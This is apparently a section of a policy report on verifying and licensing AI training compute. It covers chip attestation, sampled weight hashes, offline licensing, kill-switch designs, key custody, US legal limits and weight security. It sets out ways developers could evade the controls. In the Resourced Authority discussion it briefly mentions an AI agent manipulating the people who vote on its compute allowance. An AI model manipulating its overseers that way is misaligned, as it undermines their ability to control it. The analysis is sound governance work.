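A regulator needs evidence about the connections between chips, as well as about each chip, to know which ones took part in the same training run. Evidence about the connections would also expose a large run that the developer had declared as many small ones.

Nvidia's technology covers more chips with each generation, though a frontier run still uses far more than it can cover. On Hopper chips such as the H100, a customer that wanted several protected chips had to take the whole connected group in a server. Blackwell can divide a server's chips into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on eight B300 chips. A protected pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. Groups of four started properly and passed attestation, but problems with other software kept Yin and Wang from running calculations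 on them. A bug stopped the full test of eight.

They also found a gap in the attestation. A program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that connect the chips, and the customer can't verify which version of the program ran or how it directed the traffic. A cloud customer therefore has to trust the cloud company, and a regulator would have to trust the developer, which could link chips together and report them as separate.

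*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured protected training and inference on a server with eight B200 chips. It left out work spread over several servers, which it describes as structurally harder to protect. Nvidia advertises that its Rubin generation has the first trusted execution environment (a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter) to cover a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A fleet of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of these racks, so a regulator would still have to establish which racks worked together.

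O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips. Chips could then exchange data only with others that held the right keys, and a record of the keys would show which chips could have shared a training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a gateway device at the edge of the cluster. The device would tap the network and process all the traffic for later checking, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The design is schematic and does not cover finding undeclared chips.

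Protected mode slows some AI work. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in protected mode did the basic calculations of AI at 99.8% of its normal speed, but its throughput when serving a language model fell by 13% to 27%. The loss came from moving data between the processor and the GPU through a slow encrypted channel. In one test, changing a single software setting recovered 57% of the lost throughput. A regulator that made protected mode compulsory would therefore reduce the capacity available to customers until developers adapted their software, and would still need a separate meter.

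### Logged weights and sampled chips

Yonadav Shavit set out the first full scheme for verifying training through chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His scheme checks what the chips trained, which a meter can't do, and inspectors need to examine only a small sample of the chips.

Firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights it is working on. It then computes a *hash* of the snapshot, a short string of digits that would change completely if a single weight were different. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps a *training transcript* for each run, which includes the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

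Inspectors then choose chips at random and read their hashes. The developer has to show where each hash belongs in a declared transcript. If it can't, the chip was training something else. The developer could try to invent a transcript that fits the hashes, so inspectors rerun short stretches of training to check whether one set of saved weights leads to the next. Ansari explains that Shavit proposed doing the reruns on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because cryptographic proofs were too slow for such large computations.

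Rerunning a small part would be feasible. One thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation could do in about three days.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how many are breaking the rule. If a fraction *f* of the chips are doing so and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

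| Chips breaking the rule | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a fleet of 500,000 as for one of 50,000, so sampling suits an industry that keeps building larger data centres.

For the H100-class fleet, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in a month would take 9.6% of the chips, and about 30 checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding it. On Rubin chips with 8-bit numbers, the run would take only 0.55% of the chips, and inspectors would need about 540 checks for the same chance. If a developer spread the run over a year on the H100-class fleet, it would take 0.8% of the chips each month, and 31 checks a month for that year would again give inspectors a 95% chance of finding it.

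This arithmetic assumes that inspectors draw from a complete list, that the developer can't predict their choice, and that checking a chip used in a violation always reveals it. If a check revealed the violation only half the time, inspectors would need 600 checks instead of 300. Old hashes also have to last until the inspection, or a developer could finish a run and overwrite the evidence.

Shavit left the question of how to prove a transcript genuine to later research, and it has turned out to be difficult. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and each order produces slightly different rounding errors, so an honest rerun may not give exactly the same weights. *OVIG* (2026) says that exact repetition is hard to force in training software built for speed. It instead compares the changes that training makes to the weights, and accepts small differences within a limit set by experiment.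 The limit matters because a dishonest developer could exploit any difference that passes as a rounding error.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that reduces how much computation must be repeated to check a training run. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of layers, records the data passing between them, and gives the customer hashes of those records. The customer can later choose any block and any training step to recompute inside a protected processor. AFTUNE and OVIG are both for customers who pay someone else to train a model. A regulator has much the same problem, but the runs are far larger and the developer has more to gain from cheating.

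### Dividing the total by purpose

After measuring the total, the regulator has to determine how much compute went to each purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a finer division than the three categories in SB 27's monthly reports, separating several stages of training from evaluation, experiments, the company's own use of its models and service to customers. The paper rates collecting these figures as moderately to highly feasible, because developers probably already track compute closely to control costs, and identifies choosing the categories as the main difficulty.

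Each category leaves its own records. Training leaves transcripts and saved weights, and serving customers leaves bills. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes records of how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model read and wrote for each request. It finds that all four vendors it examined, including Amazon and Google, already produce these records at large scale.

A regulator can convert tokens to compute. A model does roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so one that uses 200 billion weights at a time does about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100-class chips reports that half its month's work, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, went to customers. That should correspond to 125 trillion tokens. If the bills show only 100 trillion, the accounts look like this:

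| Purpose | Developer's report (FLOP) | Independent evidence (FLOP) | Difference (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25, from transcripts and logged weights | None |
| Research | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25, from job records | None |
| Serving customers | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25, from billed tokens | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | 10.4 × 10^25 | 10.4 × 10^25, from signed meters | None |

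The meters agree perfectly with the report, and 10^25 FLOP is still unexplained.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. Long conversations use more compute per token, and some systems guess several words ahead and throw away the wrong ones. To measure how much compute the requests need, the regulator could rerun a sample of them on metered chips. If the gap remained, it could question the engineers and examine what the chips in the customer cluster had been running. It should also use ordinary financial auditing to check who the customers are, since a developer could pay itself through a subsidiary to pass off research as sales.

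The meter's role here is to fix the total, so that the developer can't make a gap disappear by reducing the whole figure.

### When the count is right but the category is disputed

Some work belongs in more than one category, and better meters won't settle where to put it.

Reinforcement learning is the most important case. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. Training on an answer takes three times as much computation as generating it, so a developer that generates ten answers and trains on two uses ten units of computation for generation and six for training. A classifier would label well over half the work as inference. If the law counted only the computation that updates the weights, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10^25 and fall below SB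 53's threshold.

A developer could also generate the attempts on chips it had declared as serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes making chips prove that more than 95% of their computation went to declared work, which would leave at most 5% for secret attempts. Its author guesses that this limit would make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it unless AI greatly sped up their research. But 5% of the H100-class fleet's computation is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, so two months would be enough to reach the EU's threshold.

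Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises a similar question. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate it towards training compute, but it may not be clear at the time that the data will be used for training. A developer might answer a paying customer's question in March and use the answer to train a new model in September. If it used the same answers to train five models, the law would need to say whether the compute used to generate them counts once or five times. Ansari lists related loopholes, such as transferring abilities from a large model to one whose own training stays below the threshold, and using more compute when the model answers instead of during training.

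Some systems may learn while they serve customers. If a coding assistant updates its weights every night from the day's corrections, the same computation both serves customers and trains the model. Shavit's scheme would work poorly for continuous learning because there is no finished training run for a transcript to describe.

Research use is the hardest to separate from other uses, and it would matter most under SB 27. An engineer at an AI company may ask the same model to fix a billing page and to redesign a training algorithm, and only the content of the requests distinguishes the research from the other work. Safety work also overlaps with research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer near a cap on research would have a strong incentive to classify that training as safety work.

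Lawmakers can reduce these disputes by writing rules that depend on facts an auditor can check. They could classify inference by who requested it, and treat every request from a developer's own staff or agents as research unless the developer showed otherwise. If synthetic data entered a training set, they could count the computation that generated it as training and require the developer to correct its earlier report. Auditors could then use hashes of the training data to trace a sample of it back to the jobs that produced it.

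Such rules would sometimes be unfair, for instance by counting the billing page as AI research. But a developer could predict how they would apply, and an auditor could test them without guessing at anyone's intentions. A limit on a developer's total compute would avoid the argument over what counts as research, since an auditor could check it from the meters without knowing the purpose of the work, but it would restrict service to customers as much as research.

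## Making large training runs depend on a licence

A developer needs a training licence before a large run begins, whereas a compute report covers training that has already happened. A government could enforce the licence requirement through inspectors, courts and fines alone, or it could use offline licensing to make the chips slow down or stop when they have no valid licence.

### From application to expiry

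*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* sets out a version that would run in the firmware of chips such as the H100. The design is for exports, but a domestic licence could follow the same steps:

1. The developer collects the identity number of each chip it plans to use and sends the list to the regulator. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they will do. For a large training run, it would probably want the planned amount of compute and the developer's safety tests as well.
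2. If the regulator approves, it prepares a small file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of work. It signs the file with a private key and returns it.
3. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own, so that an owner can't use one licence on thousands of chips, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
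4. The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter falls as the chip computes.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another unused licence. If it finds none, it stops computing and asks for one.

The regulator can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. If stopping it required a command instead, the owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the network. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues therefore consider withholding renewals the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). A developer could still save up licences for a time when the regulator refuses to issue more. To prevent this, the regulator could sign a new licence only after the chip attests that it has used its old ones.

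The firmware design measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because every AI chip already counts them. Its sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. But a licence in clock cycles limits running time rather than computation, so a developer that planned to run its chips at 40% of peak speed and then managed 50% would get a quarter more FLOP from the same licence. Limiting FLOP requires a meter that counts them accurately, which is harder to build.

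### A licence for 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a regulator approves a run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40% of an H100's peak speed.

allowance per chip = 10^26 ÷ 50,000 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

time until expiry = 2 × 10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

Each chip uses about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP of its allowance a day, so after 30 days it has a little less than half left.

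A real cluster would not run this evenly. If 1,000 of the chips broke down halfway through, their unused allowance of 10^24 FLOP would be lost, because each licence works on only one chip, and the run would stop 1% short. Power cuts are a bigger problem because, in the firmware design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it switches off. A power cut on day 30 would therefore lose nearly half of the allowance.

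Smaller licences would limit the loss. The developer could receive a licence each week for a week's work, about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP per chip. However, the chip must permanently record which licences it has used, and its secure memory for this may hold only tens or hundreds of entries. Weekly licences over five years would need 260. The chip could instead generate a random number whenever it starts up and accept only a licence signed for that number. It would then need no record of old licences, but the developer would need a prompt reply from the regulator after every restart.

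A simple allowance also limits the total work of a group of chips, not the size of any one training run. The developer could use its 10^26 FLOP for two runs of half the size. More worryingly, a developer with the same allowance on each of 500,000 chips could use a tenth of its total allowance for a 10^26 FLOP run that nobody had approved. To license a particular run, the regulator needs a way to tell which chips are working on it.

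### Three ways to build it

In RAND's scheme, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. The 50,000 chips in the example would then do the work of 500, and a 10^26 FLOP run would take almost 16 years. The developer could still use the chips to save its work and find out what had gone wrong. Since the scheme relies on a meter and a throttle, an attacker who disabled either one could run the chip freely.

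*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) tries to remove that weakness with the scattered security circuits, or blocks, that could also serve as a meter. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as directing data left or right, and stops it when the block's allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Each block accepts only a licence signed for a random number that the block has just generated. The block stores a public key, so an attacker who reads its memory learns nothing useful.

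Most of a block's transistors check signatures, yet 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. To use chips without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and repeat this on each chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret project, with a budget of around $1 billion, to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would enforce licences through a guarantee processor sealed in the same enclosure as the AI chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processors in a data centre could exchange signed records of their work to detect that 50,000 chips were training one model. They could then require a licence for that run but not for smaller jobs.

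A developer could get around FlexHEG by training several networks separately, each below the limit, and combining them into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable network. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than training one large model. They suggest that regulators also look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

| Design | What enforces the licence | What happens without one | Main weakness |
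|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's offline licensing | A meter and a throttle on the chip | The chip drops to 1% of normal performance | An attacker may need to defeat only one part |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | The chip stops working properly | A design flaw could stop lawful work, and new chips take years |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | The guarantee processor blocks whatever the rules forbid | One successful attack defeats it, and it is the hardest to build |

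### What engineers have built so far

As of late 2026, no company or laboratory appears to have built an AI chip that enforces a regulator's licence. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock functions already built into their Intel processors. It shows that licensed features can work in a product on sale. But it is weak evidence that they would withstand an attack by a frontier developer, which would have far more to gain from bypassing the licence than Intel's customers do.

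Petrie's security blocks exist only as a design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions one FlexHEG prototype, which uses high-resolution power measurements. Such measurements could help identify what a chip is doing, but a full FlexHEG would also have to block forbidden work. IBM and Private Machines sell four security devices whose enclosures have the highest American rating for tamper resistance. Engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to AI chips, which are larger and give off far more heat.

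Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, examined the throttle in more detail. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and looked for ways to slow it by degrees. The most effective methods restricted the chip's cache, the fast memory that holds data it will soon need again. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size made the model read prompts 80% more slowly but hardly affected how fast it wrote answers. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the model's writing. The throttles would need fewer than about 10,000 extra memory cells, and the chip would settle at its new speed in a fraction of a millisecond.

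That is useful progress, but a throttle is only one part of a licensing system. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware, and they leave it to others to decide when to slow the chip. They also note that proposals for hardware enforcement are still mostly policy ideas.

A firmware licence would be the quickest to build. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, if the chip's designer cooperated. The estimate is rough, because few people outside Nvidia know the details of its firmware. Security blocks would require a new generation of chips, and Petrie and colleagues expect that developing the physical security FlexHEG needs will take several years.

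### Keeping products running when a licence ends

A simple meter counts every operation, whether the chip is training a model or serving a customer. If the developer with 50,000 chips uses 30% of their capacity to serve customers, the training run will have used only 7 × 10^25 FLOP when the meters reach zero on day 58. The product will go offline at the same time.

The regulator could raise the total allowance to 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for both training and serving customers. But any allowance that covers both would let the developer stop serving customers and train beyond its approved limit, in this case by 43%.

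The simplest solution would be to assign each cluster a purpose and require licences only for training clusters. The regulator would still have to check that nobody was training a model on the unlicensed chips.

FlexHEG could target large training runs more precisely. Petrie and colleagues propose a set of *baseline rules* that a chip would follow when it had no valid licence. It might still run any job on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, as well as particular models that the authorities had signed as safe. Most chips that serve customers could then work without a licence, and developers would apply for one only to train large models. If the licence lapsed, the training run would stop, but the developer could keep serving its customers.

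These permissions are useful to a developer only if the regulator can't withdraw them, which makes mistakes permanent. If someone found a dangerous use for an approved model a year later, the chips would still run it. A loophole in the baseline rules could also remain open, because an owner could refuse the update that closed it. Approving individual models would also create a lot of paperwork. A developer that updated its coding assistant every week would need 52 signatures a year for that product alone.

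The results from Ma and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to give chips a smaller cache. This might slow training, which involves multiplying very large blocks of numbers, as reading a prompt does, while barely slowing the writing of answers. However, they did not test training. A smaller cache would also slow the reading of prompts, so customers who send a chatbot long documents would notice a delay before it answers.

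### When to stop a run in advance

A government could enforce a licence requirement for large training runs by punishing developers that break it, or by requiring chips that don't run without a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares these approaches to two ways of collecting tax. The chips are like payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker receives any wages, while punishing developers is like recovering unpaid tax after the tax office discovers the underpayment.

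Withholding works well for tax because a mistake costs little and is easy to refund. A mistake that stops 50,000 chips is more expensive, so prevention has to achieve more to be worthwhile. Suppose that mistaken shutdowns and delays cost the industry $100 million a year, and that enforcement by chips lowers the annual chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit exceeds the cost only if the disaster would do more than $100 billion of damage. For a $1 billion disaster, the threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53, the expected benefit is $1 million a year. This supports O'Gara and colleagues' suggestion that preventive controls be reserved for harms so great that no later penalty would be enough.

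Faster chips can also strengthen the case for prevention. Suppose a developer starts the 58-day run without permission, inspectors notice on day 20, and a court orders a halt ten days later. The legal ban has worked reasonably well, because the run is only about half finished and the court can order the developer to delete the weights. But 50,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, using 8-bit numbers at 40% of their peak speed, could finish the same run in a little over three days. No court would act in time unless the inspectors knew about the run beforehand. If the legal limit rose along with chip speed, runs above it would again take weeks, and stopping them automatically would have less of an advantage.

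Prevention also matters when a developer doesn't fear punishment. Petrie and colleagues have in mind terrorists, who are indifferent to punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. An American AI company is neither, and the nearest domestic equivalents are a company close to bankruptcy, insiders planning to seize power, or executives who believe the first extremely capable system will be worth more than any fine.

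Another advantage of a licence in the chips is that the regulator can release it in stages. It could divide the 10^26 FLOP into four parts, each lasting about two weeks, and require safety tests before signing the licence for the next part. If the tests at the halfway point revealed a dangerous ability, the run would end unless the regulator chose to sign. Under an ordinary ban, the regulator would have to order a halt and then make sure the developer obeyed.

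If the regulator approves a reckless project or rejects a safe one, the chips will enforce that decision, because they can't detect whether a run is dangerous. A legal ban backed by inspectors should usually be enough for a visible company with a run that lasts weeks. Adding enforcement by chips makes most sense when a run could cause irreversible harm and finish before a court could intervene.

### Who holds the signing keys

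Whoever can sign licences decides which large models developers may train. A single agency is the simplest choice, but one corrupt official or hacker could then approve any training run, and one hostile official could refuse every licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* therefore suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds.

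The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose five bodies each hold a key. Each year, each body has an independent 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of failing to sign a lawful licence, through incompetence or for political reasons.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that lawful licences stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
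| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring every signature gives strong protection against key theft, but it also gives each body a veto. If any one signature is enough, no single body can shut a developer down, but a thief needs only one key. Requiring three of five signatures is a sensible compromise if the bodies are independent. Five offices that all answered to the White House would offer much less protection than the table suggests. A better group might include a federal regulator, a state agency and an allied government.

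Nobody has built such a system for AI training. Ansari rates it as speculative and lists basic questions that remain unanswered, including how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them doesn't respond.

Frequent renewal makes shared control harder. In Petrie's design each security block needs its own licence, so renewing 50,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 500 million signatures. With daily renewal, that is nearly 6,000 a second. Computers can sign that quickly, but the keys would have to be in constant use on connected machines rather than kept in a vault. Officials could not meet to approve each licence, so they would have to approve a policy in advance and trust software to apply it.

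*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving the decision to the people an AI system affects. Verified people spend a special currency to support or oppose an AI agent, and the result determines how much compute the agent's next licence allows. To limit the influence of wealth, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a combined weight of (5 × 2)^2 = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 units has a weight of 36.

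The scheme is unsuitable for licensing frontier training. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from it, and want a fixed safety limit for those harms that no vote can raise. They also acknowledge that the AI agent might manipulate the people who vote on it, a problem they can't yet solve.

### Stolen keys and mistaken shutdowns

Anyone who steals the keys can sign unlimited licences, so the chips keep working but the controls no longer restrict them. If someone destroys every copy of the keys, the chips stop working permanently once their licences run out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which protects against destruction but gives thieves more opportunities to steal the keys.

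Replacing a stolen key is easy in the firmware design, because Nvidia can publish new firmware with a different key. But anyone who controlled Nvidia's own signing key could release firmware with no licence check, so that key matters as much as the regulator's. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is a permanent part of the circuit, so neither Nvidia nor the regulator can replace it, even after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, a thief with one key could forge licences for 5% of the chips for as long as they lasted.

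A network failure or a backlog at the agency could also delay a licence and stop lawful work. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices for emergencies. A grace period would help, but a long one would weaken the limit. Seven extra days at full speed would give the 50,000 chips another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. If the chips ran at a tenth of normal speed, the week would add only a tenth as much and still let engineers save their work.

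Sealed enclosures can raise false alarms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low rate could disrupt a large cluster. If each enclosure wrongly detected tampering once every ten years, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have about 14 false alarms a day. If every false alarm destroyed a chip, the developer would lose about 5,000 chips a year. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, which would put the loss at $125 million a year. A domestic regulator that can send inspectors should therefore prefer enclosures that record tampering to ones that destroy the chip.

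Nobody knows how often these faults would occur, because nobody has run a licensing system on a large cluster. A regulator could find out cheaply by issuing licences for a year with the throttle turned off and counting how many chips would have stopped by mistake.

### Political abuse

A government that can refuse a licence can punish a company it dislikes. It might delay approval for a developer that had criticised the president, or demand an unrelated favour in return. Short licences increase this power. Over the 58-day run, a developer with weekly licences has to ask nine times instead of once, and has more to lose each time. But short licences also let a regulator stop a run that turns out to be dangerous, and no technical design removes this conflict.

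The law could reduce the room for abuse by limiting licensing to runs above a high threshold, listing the permitted reasons for refusal and setting a deadline for each decision. O'Gara and colleagues recommend applying controls only to the highest-risk hardware, publishing reports on how officials use their powers and reviewing the rules at least once a year. Petrie and colleagues point out that a general rule built into every chip is harder to abuse than a power to decide each case, because officials can't easily turn it against one company. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would be such a rule, but it would also block large runs that everyone agreed were safe.

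Baseline rules would protect the companies too. Petrie and colleagues compare them to a bill of rights, since they would guarantee that companies could always do some computing. An official who refused a licence could delay a developer's next model, but the developer could still earn income from its existing ones.

Open designs address the suspicion that a chip does more than the government admits. Similar suspicion met the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let authorised officials listen to encrypted phone calls. Opponents objected to the threat to privacy and found weaknesses in the technology, and hardly anyone adopted it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of a governance mechanism so that developers can see exactly what it does. Independent laboratories could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published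 design.

Chip designers may fear that publishing their designs would help competitors and attackers. Publishing only the licensing circuits would address much of the concern about competitors. The concern about attackers is harder to settle, although Petrie's design contains no secret that an attacker could steal from the chip.

### Limits in American law

The US government has some authority to require licensing in exported chips. Burga explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to export licences, and proposes offline licensing as one way to meet them. That authority doesn't obviously extend to chips that American companies buy and use at home. Requiring licensing in those chips would almost certainly take a new statute, and none of the main bills in Congress at the end of 2026 clearly includes such a requirement.

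Even with a statute, a chip that stops automatically is hard to reconcile with how American agencies normally handle licences. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies act, usually requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending a licence, with exceptions for deliberate violations and public safety. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. A chip that stopped on the expiry date while the agency was still considering the application might therefore put the agency in breach of the Act. Congress could write an exception, or the regulator could automatically issue short licences to cover the wait.

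The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving a company of property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing first. Courts allow faster action in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. The amendment also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. At Burga's prices, an order that made 50,000 chips useless would affect $1.25 billion of hardware, and the developer would probably claim compensation. Its claim would be weaker if it had bought the chips knowing that they needed a licence.

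Developers might also argue that training a model is a form of expression, though it is unsettled whether courts would agree. If they did, a licence would be harder to defend than a penalty after the fact, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak.

Court review is the usual safeguard against an unlawful refusal, but even after a judge orders a licence to be issued, the chips can't restart until someone with a key signs it. Congress could let a court-appointed custodian issue short emergency licences while a case continued. A company with a good case would then lose days of training instead of months, but the custodian's key would also need protecting.

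### Nvidia's opposition to kill switches

Offline licensing on Nvidia's chips needs Nvidia's help, because the chips run only firmware that the company has signed. Nvidia opposes kill switches in its products and argues that hackers could exploit mandatory controls.

Nvidia has reason to call offline licensing a kill switch, although supporters of location checks have a good answer to the same objection. The CAIS Action Fund, which advocates location checks, argues that they are not a kill switch because they couldn't disable a chip or slow it down. It also quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Offline licensing, by contrast, is designed to disable or slow chips, and the regulator controls it rather than the user.

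The security argument has some merit. A hacker couldn't send a stop command to chips that only respond to licences, but could attack the servers that issue the licences. If those servers stayed down for longer than the licences lasted, every American frontier developer might lose the use of its chips at about the same time. Long licences, staggered expiry dates and a fallback to baseline rules would reduce the danger. A flaw in the licensing circuits would be worse, because Nvidia can't repair a circuit after it has sold the chip.

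Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist. Foreign customers may not want chips that an American official could turn off, and Nvidia sells the same basic designs at home and abroad. Firmware licensing could ease this concern, because Nvidia could install it only on chips for American frontier developers. Petrie's security blocks would be part of the silicon in every chip of that design, so Nvidia would have to disable them permanently at the factory before selling the chip elsewhere, and convince foreign buyers that it had done so.

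Congress could order Nvidia to cooperate, but Burga prefers to reward companies that build secure chips, warning that blanket requirements may force companies to adopt features before they are commercially viable. For exports, the reward would be permission to sell more chips. For domestic use, the reward could be a limit on legal liability, which Chandra and colleagues propose for companies that keep their AI systems within the compute a licence allows. A developer that valued this protection would ask Nvidia for licensed chips, giving Nvidia a customer for a feature it now opposes. Google would need separate terms because it designs the chips on which it trains its models.

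## Limiting the theft and use of model weights

Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without paying for its training or asking a regulator's permission. A government can try to keep the weights from leaving the developer's data centre or to keep a stolen copy from running elsewhere. The first depends on the developer's buildings, networks and chips, which are all under a court's jurisdiction, while the second depends on chips that the thief chooses.

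Regulators and developers both want to prevent the theft of model weights, whereas a developer may have a reason to understate its compute or breach its licence. A developer may still spend too little on protecting its weights, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

### How secure the weights are now

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels that people in the field still use.

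| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres; weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data; weights protected while in use |
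| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

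Developers have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic described new limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Its accompanying report also lists a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions, and describes the protections as aimed at thieves who don't work for a state.

Protection against state hackers is still the main gap. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December on RAND assessments that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in its own risk report in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting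 against them.

Governments have done less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law specifies a security level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Faisal quotes, thinks the companies could do much more and that governments should require them to.

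The most detailed plan for reaching the highest level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published as a draft in March, is designed to defend against an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they would need to start now on the buildings and chips that take years to prepare.

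### Weights that only approved chips can decrypt

Developers can encrypt weights on a disk with ordinary software. The difficulty is that a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the server may be able to copy them at that moment. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by decrypting data only inside a trusted execution environment, the hardware's protected area. For model weights, it could work as follows:

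1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. A chip that needs the weights sends an attestation report, which shows that it is genuine and runs approved firmware and software.
3. The key server checks the report and sends the key in a form that only that chip can open.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area, and encrypts any sensitive data that it sends to other chips or back to the server.

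If the weights are encrypted, a thief who copied the disk or intercepted traffic between the chips would get only unreadable data. That data would also be useless on a chip from Nvidia or Huawei, so encryption helps prevent the use of stolen weights as well. This protection disappears if the thief obtains the key or a decrypted copy.

The choice of approved software matters as much as the chip. If an attacker could get the key server to approve a program that printed the weights, encryption wouldn't protect them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want chips that hold the most sensitive weights to run only software that the developer has tested and signed. They warn that this may not be enough, because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data, and current chips can't prevent that.

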